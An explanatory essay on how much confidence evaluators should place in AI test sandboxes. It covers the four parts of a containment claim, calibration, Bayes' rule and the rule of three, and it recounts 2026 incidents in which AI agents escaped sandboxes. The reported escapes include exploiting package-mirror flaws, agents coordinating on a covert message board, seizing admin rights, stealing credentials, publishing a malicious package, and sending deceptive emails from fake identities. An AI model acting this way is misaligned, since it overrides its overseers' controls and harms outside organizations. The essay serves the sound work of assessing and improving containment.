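# How confident evaluators should be that a sandbox or indirect interface blocks a hazard

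## What is being claimed when a barrier is said to contain a hazard?

Containment means running something that could do harm inside a barrier that keeps the harm in. Laboratories handle dangerous viruses in sealed cabinets, and software companies open suspicious files on machines that hold nothing of value. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) do something similar with their own models. Evaluators who test a model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, often have to let it write code, run it, look at the result and try again. An AI system that works this way is called an agent. The evaluators rely on software, hardware and rules to keep the agent's actions inside the test.

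A hazard is a source of possible harm, here usually something the system might do, such as attacking a stranger's server. A barrier is anything people rely on to stop the hazard, whether software, hardware, a procedure or a person. A breach occurs when the contained system gets past the barrier, even if no harm follows. A containment claim states that a named barrier will keep a named hazard from causing harm, for a stated use and period. A claim that omits any of these details is hard to check. Cynthia Irvine, in *The Reference Monitor Concept as a Unifying Principle in Computer Security Education*, complains that system requirements too often ask only for "security", which she calls meaningless because they don't say what the system should be secure against.

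The most common barrier in AI testing is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what the program inside can reach. The definitions in NIST's *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, all describe an environment that allows a program only a restricted set of permissions. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), distinguishes restrictions on the tools a model may use, its access to the host (the computer running the sandbox), and its contact with other systems over a network. A sandbox can tightly restrict access to the host while restricting network access only loosely. AISI built the toolkit partly because some existing sandboxes ran code safely but were too restrictive for many realistic tasks, which require access to files or the internet.

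Evaluators often settle this conflict with an indirect interface, an intermediary through which a contained system gets limited outside access. Three examples show how different these interfaces can be.

- A package mirror. Programmers install packages, bundles of ready-made code, from public collections on the internet. A mirror is a local server that supplies those packages to machines with no internet connection of their own. OpenAI (2026) described a test environment in which agents could use the network only to install packages, through an internally hosted proxy and cache (and from which its models nonetheless reached the open internet that July).
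- A human who relays commands. In early tests of GPT-4, as ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* recounts, a researcher took browsing commands from the agent, did the typing and clicking, and gave back the contents of the page as text. The researcher was standing in for an unfinished browsing tool and was not there as a safeguard, but the arrangement is the same one that a cautious evaluator might choose.
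- A text-only channel. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, discussed in 2002 the proposal to keep an AI in sealed hardware whose one connection to the world is a line of text to its programmers. His objection was that a sufficiently intelligent system could persuade the person reading to let it out.

An intermediary who relays a contained system's actions is part of the barrier, but also part of the outside world that the system can influence. The ARC Evals researcher tried to make sense of the agent's ambiguous commands, as a helpful person would, and the agent hired a worker on an online marketplace through the clicks the researcher relayed. The claim "the agent has no internet access" would have been true of the agent's own connection but misleading about what it could do through the researcher.

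### Four parts of a containment claim

A typical claim is that a particular sandbox, with its package mirror, will keep the agent from reaching any outside computer during 10,000 test runs next month. This claim combines four statements, any one of which can be false while the others are true.

1. Setup: the barrier is in place as described.
2. Coverage: every path from the agent to the outside goes through the barrier.
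3. Strength: the barrier withstands the system inside.
4. Persistence: all of this stays true for the whole period.

Setup fails when the machines are not configured as the design specifies. For example, an engineer might open a second network connection to fix a fault and forget to close it. Studying the design more closely would not reveal this problem, because the design itself is fine.

Coverage fails when a path exists that nobody listed. In AISI's toolkit, the program that runs the evaluation sits outside the sandbox and sends commands in, which keeps control out of the agent's hands. AISI acknowledges that a future agent might try to attack that program from inside the sandbox, so this path belongs on the list even though the separation is sensible. A path can also run through a person. Yudkowsky ran his proposal as a role-play, with one person as the AI and another as the gatekeeper.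 The rules excluded the case of an AI that talks a night janitor with a phone into helping, which was reasonable because he wanted to know whether the gatekeeper could be persuaded. A good result from that game would not prove containment, because the game did not test the path through the janitor.

A barrier's strength depends partly on the system it contains. A barrier that holds against a model with little skill at finding software flaws may not hold against one that can discover flaws unknown to the manufacturer. The claim that a sandbox is secure is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which system is inside, with what tools and how much time. Persistence can fail through ordinary maintenance, such as a software update or a changed password policy. It can also fail without any change to the barrier, if the evaluators put a more capable model behind it.

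The reference monitor is a well-known precedent for this analysis in computer security. A 1972 report for the US Air Force introduced it as an abstract description of any mechanism that controls which programs may use which resources. According to Irvine, the mechanism must be invoked at every access, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to analyze and test completely. The first requirement is coverage, the second is a large part of strength, and the third concerns whether anyone could find out that the mechanism works. Irvine treats persistence separately, as part of managing a system's configuration over its life. The US federal catalogue of security controls still contains the three requirements, as reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, but none of its standard baselines includes them, even the one for high-impact systems. Real sandboxes, which rely on an operating system and a package server,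 are seldom small enough for complete analysis and testing.

The claim is true only if all four parts are true, so an evaluator should be less confident in the claim than in each part. If they are 95% sure of each part and their doubts are independent, they should be about 81% sure of the claim (0.95⁴). If the doubts are positively correlated, the figure is higher, but it can't exceed 95%.

### Failure probability and credence

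That 95% is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim, given as a probability. The failure probability is the chance of a breach in one run, or in a stated number of runs. People easily confuse the two because both can be written as percentages. A single sentence can contain both, as in "I am 70% sure that the chance of a breach is below 1 in 10,000 per run."

An evaluator's credence and a barrier's failure probability change for different reasons. Reading the sandbox's configuration changes the credence but not the failure probability, while closing a forgotten network connection lowers the failure probability even if the evaluator never hears of it. Two evaluators with different information can also reasonably hold different credences about the same barrier. An evaluator can have a low credence that a barrier is flawed even when its failure probability is very high. For example,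 if a misconfigured sandbox lets the agent out whenever it tries one common operation, the failure probability may be close to 1, while an evaluator who has not looked gives 5% to the possibility that anything is wrong.

A single outcome rarely shows that a credence was mistaken, since unlikely things happen, but a long series of outcomes can. Calibration is the match between credences and outcomes. About 90% of the claims that a well-calibrated person holds with 90% credence turn out true. The table gives invented figures for an evaluator who made 390 containment claims and later learned whether each one was true.

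| Credence that the barrier would hold | Claims made | Barriers that held | Share that held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| 80% | 50 | 41 | 82% |
| 90% | 100 | 81 | 81% |
| 99% | 200 | 182 | 91% |

This evaluator is well calibrated at 70% and 80% and overconfident above that. The last row is the most worrying because 18 of the 200 claims made at 99% confidence failed, when the evaluator should have expected about 2. Although the gap is only eight percentage points, anyone who planned around the stated figure faced nine times the expected number of breaches.

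Calibration is a limited test of an evaluator's judgment. Someone who knows that 85% of barriers hold and answers "85%" every time is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a good barrier from a bad one. Checking calibration at high confidence also requires many outcomes. Claims held at 99.99% should fail about once in 10,000 cases, and probably no evaluator has a record long enough to test that. Unnoticed breaches also make the record look better than it is, because they are counted as barriers that held.

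### Per run and per campaign

A failure probability means little without its unit. Suppose the chance of a breach is 1 in 10,000 per run, which sounds reassuring, and the evaluators plan a campaign of 10,000 runs. If the runs are independent, so that the result of one tells nothing about the next, the chance of getting through all of them without a breach is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 10,000 times, or about 0.37. The chance of at least one breach is the remainder, about 63%. In general, for a failure probability p per run and n independent runs:

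chance of at least one breach = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With the same p, a campaign of 100 runs has about a 1% chance of a breach, one of 1,000 runs about 9.5%, and one of 50,000 runs more than 99%. The 10,000-run campaign produces one breach on average, but its chance of having any breach is 63% rather than 100% because some such campaigns would have more than one and others none. To keep that chance down to 1%, the evaluators would need a failure probability of about one in a million per run.

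Independence between runs is a strong assumption. Suppose a hurricane has a 1 in 5 chance of striking a stretch of coast and would bring rain all day if it did. The chance of rain from the storm is then about 1 in 5 for any one hour and about the same for the whole day. Similarly, if the only danger to a barrier is a hidden flaw that would let the agent out on every run, adding runs barely raises the total risk. Most real cases probably lie between independence and this complete dependence. An evaluator who quotes a failure probability should therefore say what counts as a run (ten minutes or a week of activity), how many runs there will be, and whether the same weakness could affect them all.

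### Bayes' rule

Credences should change with evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. For a flaw in a barrier and the result of a test, it reads:

credence in the flaw after the result = (credence before × chance of the result if the flaw exists) ÷ (overall chance of the result)

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a sandbox has a serious flaw. They run a test that detects such a flaw 70% of the time and never raises a false alarm, and it finds nothing. Out of 100 sandboxes like this one, 20 would have the flaw, and the test would miss it in 6 of them. The other 80 would all pass. So 6 of the 86 sandboxes that pass would have the flaw, and the evaluator should lower their estimate from 20% to about 7%.

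The same calculation is often quicker in odds. Before the test, the odds of a flaw are 1 to 4. A flawed sandbox is 0.3 times as likely to pass as a sound one, so after a pass the odds are 0.3 to 4, which is a probability of about 7%, as before. Only that ratio affects the update, so if flawed and sound sandboxes were equally likely to pass, a pass would leave the odds unchanged, however much work the test involved.

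### Believing, inspecting and trying to defeat

Safety engineers in fields such as nuclear power and aviation use a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) says the conclusion has to be about outcomes, so showing that the design meets a standard is not enough by itself. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to show that it is safe enough.

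Buhl and colleagues' illustrative safety case for an AI model separates several of the things distinguished above. The risk is unacceptable if the model has a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The developer's confidence in each claim is recorded separately. The case expires once the model has improved beyond a set margin, and the developer must then write a new one.

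Evaluators may have very different grounds for saying that a barrier works. Some believe it because the software has a good reputation or a colleague set it up. Such a belief can be reasonable and even well calibrated, but it depends on other people's work and on how similar their situation was. Others inspect the barrier itself by reading the configuration on the running machines, listing the paths out, and checking that each goes where the diagram shows. Inspection is the natural way to test setup, and it helps with coverage to the extent that the inspector's list is complete. It gives weaker evidence about strength, since an inspector can confirm that all traffic passes through a package mirror without learning whether the mirror has an undiscovered flaw.

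Red-teaming is an authorized attempt by people or AI systems to defeat the barrier. A successful attempt shows that the barrier, as it then stood, could be defeated. The value of a failed attempt as evidence depends on who made it. In its plans for research on safety cases, AISI treats a red team's failure to break a safeguard as evidence only if there is a positive argument that the team was capable and had good incentives to succeed. The permitted methods also matter, including whether the team could learn from one attempt and try again. A team that spends an afternoon on a barrier, with no second attempt, tests it much less thoroughly than an agent might over 10,000 runs.

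Repairs make the evidence harder to interpret. The 1972 Air Force report described "tiger teams" that broke into systems and told the vendors how. Irvine says the vendors' repairs usually introduced new flaws, which the teams quickly exploited. The report concluded that no amount of repair could give users confidence in a system whose designers had not made it secure from the start. That may be too pessimistic to apply to every modern sandbox, but a repaired barrier is partly new, and an evaluator who has only confirmed that the old attack no longer works has not yet tried to defeat the repaired barrier.

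## What happened when AI laboratories relied on such claims in 2026?

Between January and September 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each reached the open internet from tests that their designers had meant to seal off. In most of these cases, the models then broke into strangers' computers. OpenAI's failure in July is the best documented. During that incident, staff closed the holes they knew about, and the agents found another.

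### A barrier that the agents defeated

In August OpenAI published a technical report on how its agents got out of their sandboxes and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent worked in its own container, an isolated workspace on a shared machine, and got its software packages through OpenAI's internal package mirror. OpenAI believed the mirror let agents install what they needed without internet access. OpenAI mentions existing security validation and red-teaming, but doesn't say whether anyone had tried to defeat the mirror itself.

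On 8 May, two months before the break-in, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it could not reach. It tried to get online through the package service and failed. On 12 May another agent, missing a different file, left a note on the service asking others to upload it, and such notes grew into a message board. The agents could do this without exploiting a flaw because OpenAI had given them all the same login credentials for the service. By 26 May, agents had found a flaw in the package service that let them reach outside computers through it. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed internet access that the rules did not allow.

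Some people at OpenAI had direct evidence in late May that the containment claim was false, but the work continued. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Agents had taken administrator rights over the service the day before the alert, but responders discovered this only on 5 July, after the agents' heavy traffic had crashed the service.

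The responders took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over 5 and 6 July they removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the vulnerable functions they had identified and restricted the requests that agents could make. A rebuilt service came online early on 6 July, and three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service had started, agents were on the internet again through a separate flaw that nobody had known about.

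The failed attempts on 6 July showed at most that the old route was closed. Two serious flaws had already been found in the package service by then, which should have raised estimates of the chance of finding a third. Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a public log of these incidents, points to the notes for a later release of the same software, which list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI staff.

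The system inside the barrier had also changed. The model responsible for most of the break-in had trained during the weeks when the message board and the outside route were both available. OpenAI later found that agents' out-of-bounds probing had increased during one of the training runs behind that model. However effective the barrier was in April, by July it had to contain a more practised model. Inspecting the package service would not have revealed this failure of persistence.

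The agents also had a reason to look for a way out, because no model had ever correctly answered 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks. Of the tasks discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198. Agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its live systems. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* reports that Hugging Face's security team detected the activity independently. The company announced an intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's own data.

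OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July and was about agents tampering with OpenAI's internal systems, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. On 20 July, responders found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved, and the two companies concluded that they were probably investigating the same incident.

The claim failed mainly on strength. Requests did go through the package service, as the design intended, but the service could not withstand agents that searched it for flaws. On 9 July, an agent that had taken over the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked it, but the agent then bypassed those controls through the package service. The message board was a failure of coverage, because OpenAI had meant the containers to be isolated and apparently nobody had counted the package service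 as a path between them.

How long the false belief lasted depends on whose belief is meant. Agents had found a way out at least 40 days before the discovery on 5 July, and after the repair they had another for 11 days before the alert. One internal team had grounds for doubt during nearly all of that time. Yet OpenAI says that even in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered. It concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The person who decides whether to restart an evaluation may therefore lack evidence that a colleague has had for weeks.

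### A barrier that was never in place

OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, stopped all its cyber evaluations and began searching its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, among 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, the company found six in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organizations. The six runs belonged to three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic reached two of the three organizations before publishing, and neither had noticed the break-in.

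All six runs took place in test environments belonging to Irregular, a company that assesses the cybersecurity risks of new models for AI laboratories. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a machine on a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left internet access open without either company knowing.

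The claim was wrong about the setup, and it seems to have rested largely on each company's assumptions about what the other had configured. Anthropic says that carefully validating all internet access paths before testing and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Both companies could also have reviewed the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly.

According to Anthropic, OpenAI's models escaped by exploiting an unknown flaw, while Claude went through an open path. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that Irregular made a similar point and insisted there had been no "sandbox escape". This distinction fairly describes what the models did, but it suggests that the barrier around Claude was weaker than OpenAI's, which took some skill to defeat.

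The difference affects what an evaluator should have done beforehand. Trying to open an outside web page from the machines in Irregular's environment would probably have exposed the mistake within minutes. The same attempt would have failed in OpenAI's sandbox, and the evaluator might have become more confident in a barrier that was about to be breached. The two kinds of failure are not completely distinct, though. In one of the three incidents, Claude Mythos 5 got online with credentials it had found inside the exercise, so a check run only from its starting machine might have missed that path.

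The false claim also did harm directly, because the evaluators had passed it on to the model. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public collection from which most Python software is installed, and 15 outside systems ran it within about an hour. In July, Anthropic attributed this to Claude's belief that the real systems were part of the simulation. In a September assessment, the company withdrew much of this explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model said. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly recognized about 1% as real during the incident.

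Even so, an accurate statement about the barrier might have helped. The researchers re-ran parts of the incident with edited evidence. Hints that the internet was real barely changed what Mythos 5 did, but telling it outright that it had reached a live host on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route every time. In 22% of those re-runs, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead. Because the replays used edited evidence and simulated responses, the exact percentages probably shouldn't be taken too seriously.

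The September assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Anthropic's July search, which relied on an AI agent to find the relevant records, had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. This brought the total to seven runs in four incidents, all in environments built by the same partner. The January incident happened three months before the earliest of the other three.

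Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar or greater severity. This is much better evidence than the July review, particularly because the search found every known case. But it still depends on the first scan detecting signs of internet access and on one Claude model judging the transcripts of others.

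### One vendor and four laboratories

Irregular's environments also caused problems for OpenAI, Meta and Google. Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July, and two days later Irregular notified OpenAI of an incident involving OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI (2026), the model in that case was also told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, which the model attacked and entered.

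*Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (Claims Journal, 2026) quotes Meta's statement that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. Willison quotes press reports that in May a Gemini model broke into three companies during a test run by Irregular, once by guessing passwords and twice with credentials it found in a public repository. Google said the model ended each intrusion after working out that the company was real.

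It is unclear whether these incidents reflect several failures or one. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that every disclosure after Anthropic's concerned the same underlying issue, which came from a single test scenario. OpenAI's incident fits that account well, because it involved the same coincidence of names that Anthropic described in its first incident. Meta's statement is too brief to confirm it, though it calls the breach similar to earlier ones. Google's case is harder to fit, because it involved three companies and Irregular wrote its account before Google had disclosed anything. Anthropic also says that each of its first three incidents used a different fictional scenario. Most likely, unintended internet access was common to all the cases, and the confusion over a name explains only some of them. A single vendor's mistake can therefore appear as four laboratories'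 failures, which matters for anyone counting barriers.

Irregular normally searches for existing companies and websites before it settles on a fictional name, but its search missed this little-known domain. Even a thorough search could become outdated if someone registered a matching name the following week, so Irregular now plans to repeat the check continuously. The search guarded only against confusing a real company or website with a fictional one, and could not have detected that the connection was open.

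The problem was also hard to notice during a test, because the logs of a hacking exercise are full of hacking and a monitor that flags suspicious behavior flags nearly everything. Irregular says that the problem usually arose late in a run, often after hundreds of steps. It also says that it has fixed the issues and added safeguards, although CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* notes that it gave few details.

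### A quicker discovery in September

OpenAI had another failure after it expanded its monitoring. Business Today reports that during a training run in September, a model reached the live internet by exploiting a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

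This case has elements of both kinds of failure, since the barrier was misconfigured and the model still had to find and use the mistake. The 15-minute response is encouraging compared with the weeks that passed in May and June, but it is measured from the moment the model got out. The misconfiguration may have existed for much longer, and any claim during that time that the run was sealed off was wrong.

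OpenAI also replayed the records of the July attack through its new monitoring. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. The test is useful but easier than the next incident will be, because OpenAI built the expanded system after learning what had gone wrong in July.

### Internet access by design

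The AISI incident superficially resembles the others, and press coverage often grouped them together. From 25 to 28 July, AISI recorded 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet during 122 attempts at two hacking exercises. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and reports that all 19 belonged to a few connected behaviors. Agents created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to the maintainers of a piece of software there. AISI said that these attempts failed and that it knew of no real-world harm.

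AISI had deliberately turned on internet access so that the agents could download tools and work under conditions closer to a real attacker's. Nobody had claimed that a barrier would keep them offline. The prompt identified which simulated networks were in scope and named several systems that were not, but it did not spell out how the agents could use the open internet. OpenAI says AISI regards that omission as a possible contributing cause.

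AISI's expectation about behavior was wrong. CyberScoop quotes it as saying that the severity was one "that we did not anticipate". Willison was surprised that there was no network sandboxing at all, but found the outcome entirely unsurprising given that AISI had also switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. AISI did notice quickly, when its security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour of that. Evaluators who know that the internet is on have a reason to watch the traffic, which the people running the Irregular tests lacked because they believed there was no traffic.

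### The cases compared

| Case | What evaluators believed | What they had checked | False part of the claim | How long the belief was false | Who discovered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before the repair | Agents could get packages but not the internet | Not stated for the package service | Strength; coverage for the message board | At least 26 May to 5 July | An internal team saw signs in May; responders found the compromise after a crash |
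| OpenAI, after the repair | The fixes had closed the way out | Known flaws, now blocked | Strength | 8 to 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring, through unrelated activity |
| Anthropic, three incidents | No internet access | No careful validation of all access paths | Setup | April to late July | Anthropic's review of old runs |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | No internet access | As above; the July review missed it | Setup | January to August | Anthropic staff gathering records for METR |
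| OpenAI, at Irregular | No internet access and a fictional target | The fictional name | Setup | Start not stated; until late July | Irregular |
| Meta, at Irregular | No internet access | Not stated | Setup | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google, at Irregular | Model would meet only simulated targets | Not stated | Apparently setup | May to July | Not stated; public after a newspaper's inquiry |
| OpenAI, September | Training run was sealed off | Not stated | Setup | Flagged within 15 minutes of access; age of the mistake not stated | OpenAI's monitoring |
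| UK AISI | Agents would stay in scope while online | Not applicable, since access was deliberate | None | Not applicable | AISI's monitoring |

### Why these cases give no failure rate

This table includes only failures that someone noticed and made public, and both steps depended a good deal on luck. OpenAI's alert of 19 July led to its disclosure, which prompted Anthropic's review. Anthropic then contacted Irregular, which contacted OpenAI. If the agents had left OpenAI's internal systems alone that day, several of the other cases might still be unknown.

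Public disclosure was also unreliable. Google knew about its incidents in July but confirmed them only on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. It said the incidents had not warranted disclosure because the model did no harm and stopped each time. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that Irregular's post-mortem did not give the total number of incidents, and the company had earlier declined to say whether there were more.

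In other cases, outsiders found the evidence. Willison's log includes a report by independent researchers that OpenAI agents with supposedly controlled web access had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages through public wikis. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites and found edits by OpenAI's agents there too. Disclosures continued into November, though not all involved a barrier. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes an OpenAI agent that wrote scripts to copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient but never ran them, so no barrier had to stop them.

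The record also lacks successes, because a sandbox that holds for a year produces no incident report. Nobody has published a count of the containment claims that laboratories made in 2026 and that turned out to be true. Without those successes, failure looks more typical than it is. The table also omits failures that nobody noticed, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. That figure measures how often a model did something to a real outsider, not how often the barrier was missing. If an environment is open to the internet for 10,000 runs and a model misuses the connection in one of them, the statement that the model had no internet access was false in all 10,000. Anthropic's figure of six runs in 141,006 has the same limitation.

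## How much does a record without failures prove?

Most evaluators who make a containment claim have never seen their own barrier fail. They have to decide how much confidence to place in a series of runs in which nobody noticed a breach. Surgeons face the same problem when they estimate the risk of a complication that none of their patients has had yet.

### The rule of three

Suppose a sandbox has a failure probability of p per run and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs all pass without a breach is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is high, a long clean record would take a lot of luck. The usual approach is to find the value of p at which the record would have had only a 5% chance of happening, and to treat anything higher as implausible:

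(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the 95% upper bound on the failure probability. Taking natural logarithms of the equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero.

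| Clean runs (n) | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three (3/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95%, or 1 in 34 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299%, or 1 in 334 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.00999%, or 1 in 10,015 | 0.01% |

The 3/n shortcut overstates the upper bound on the failure rate when the record is very short. After 10 clean runs it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%. Browne, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, found that 3/(n + 1.7) stays within about 1% of the exact figure even for a handful of runs. When OpenAI's rebuilt package service came online last July, three early attempts to reach the internet through it failed. Three clean results give an upper bound of 63%, assuming the attempts were a fair sample of what the agents would later try.

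Evaluators can also use the rule to work out how much testing a campaign requires. For the chance of any breach in 10,000 runs to be at most 1%, the failure probability per run must be no more than about one in a million. Getting the 95% bound that low would take 3 million clean runs, 300 times as many as the campaign itself. With the same 1% target, this ratio holds for a campaign of any size.

The 95% means that if p were exactly at the bound, only 5% of such test series would have no failures. The probability that p is below the bound also depends on what the evaluator had reason to believe before the test, so it need not be 95%.

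### Starting from a prior

A prior is a set of credences held before seeing the data. The simplest one for this problem is the uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Averaged over all those values, the chance of n clean runs is 1/(n + 1), and the chance of n + m clean runs is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the chance of the longer record by the chance of the shorter one gives the chance that m more runs will be clean, given that n already have been:

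chance that the next m runs are clean = (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

With m = 1 this is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so the chance of a breach on the next run is 1/(n + 2). After 1,000 clean runs, that is 1 in 1,002. The chance of getting through another 1,000 is 1,001/2,001, or about one half. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reach the same result for continuously running programs in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. After t hours without a failure, an observer who started from their version of complete ignorance should give even odds to another t hours without one.

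Even odds may seem harsh after 1,000 successes, partly because of the uniform prior. It assigns a 50% probability to the sandbox leaking in more than half of all runs, which hardly anyone would believe of a sandbox that a competent engineer had set up. Here is how the answer after 1,000 clean runs changes with the prior.

| Belief before the test | Chance of a breach on the next run | Chance that the next 1,000 runs are clean |
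|---|---|---|
| Every value of p is equally likely | 1 in 1,002 | 50% |
| Jeffreys prior, a standard alternative that gives more weight to values near 0 and 1 | 1 in 2,002 | 71% |
| Uniform, updated on 9,000 earlier clean runs of the same barrier | 1 in 10,002 | 91% |
| 80% that there is no flaw, 20% that a flaw causes a breach in 1 run in 5,000 | About 1 in 29,000 | 97% |

Statisticians use both the uniform prior and the Jeffreys prior to represent having no information, but after a record without failures, the two give probabilities of failure on the next run that differ by a factor of two. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* notes that priors of this kind can give conflicting results when an event has never happened, and recommends using real information instead. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar problem with one common way of representing ignorance, which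 works tolerably well once there have been some failures but breaks down when there have been none.

The test contributed very little to the last row of the table, even though that row looks the most reassuring. A flaw that causes a breach in 1 run in 5,000 would stay hidden through 1,000 runs about 82% of the time, so the evaluator's credence in the flaw falls only from 20% to 17%. The probability they give to the next 1,000 runs being clean rises only from 96.4% before the test to 96.9% after it. If the suspected flaw let the agent out in 1 run in 100, the same clean record would almost rule it out.

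Littlewood and Strigini give a more extreme example. Suppose a customer wants even odds that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but will test it for only 1,000 hours. In one of their cases, an observer who puts the odds at 50% after a test without a failure must have put them at about 46% before it. People who are very confident in a barrier after modest testing were mostly confident already, and an outsider should ask what that earlier confidence was based on.

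Using the upper bound as the estimate can lead to bad decisions, though some evaluators do it to avoid choosing a prior and to err on the safe side. Suppose a team must choose between a new sandbox with 100 clean runs and an old one with two breaches in 100. Comparing the new one's bound of 3% with the old one's observed rate of 2% favors the old one, which has the worse record. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing methods like this, and adds that combining several bounds makes the result even more pessimistic. For example, if a campaign uses ten unrelated test environments once each, and each has 1,000 clean runs behind it, adding the ten bounds gives a 3% risk. Uniform priors for all ten give an expected risk of about 1% and a 95% bound of about 1.6%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* also criticizes deliberately conservative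 figures, and argues for reporting the full range of uncertainty.

### Very small failure probabilities

Aviation engineers ran into these limits long before AI laboratories did. Regulators wanted less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Such a strict target makes sense for a whole fleet. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, at this rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

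*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how much testing would be needed to check a similar requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. It assumes, as the rule of three does, that the failure probability stays constant. A program that just meets the requirement fails about once in 10 billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for one failure, and with 10,000 copies running at once they would still wait 114 years. A reliable estimate needs more than one failure, so testing would have to take even longer.

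Finding and fixing flaws during the test has diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini examined the failure record of a command and control system whose developers repaired it after each failure. By the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the average time to the next failure, and by the 130th it was 70 times. Flaws that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later flaws take longer to find, and fixing them improves the software less. In some large systems, about a third of the flaws caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new flaw, and the only direct way to gain confidence in the repaired version is to run it for another long period without failures.

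Butler and Finelli allow one exception. If a system rarely receives inputs but testers can try each one quickly, a feasible test can cover centuries of use. At a tenth of a second per test, a system that gets one input a month would need only 16 days of testing to meet the same target. They considered this optimistic because slow systems usually take longer to process each input.

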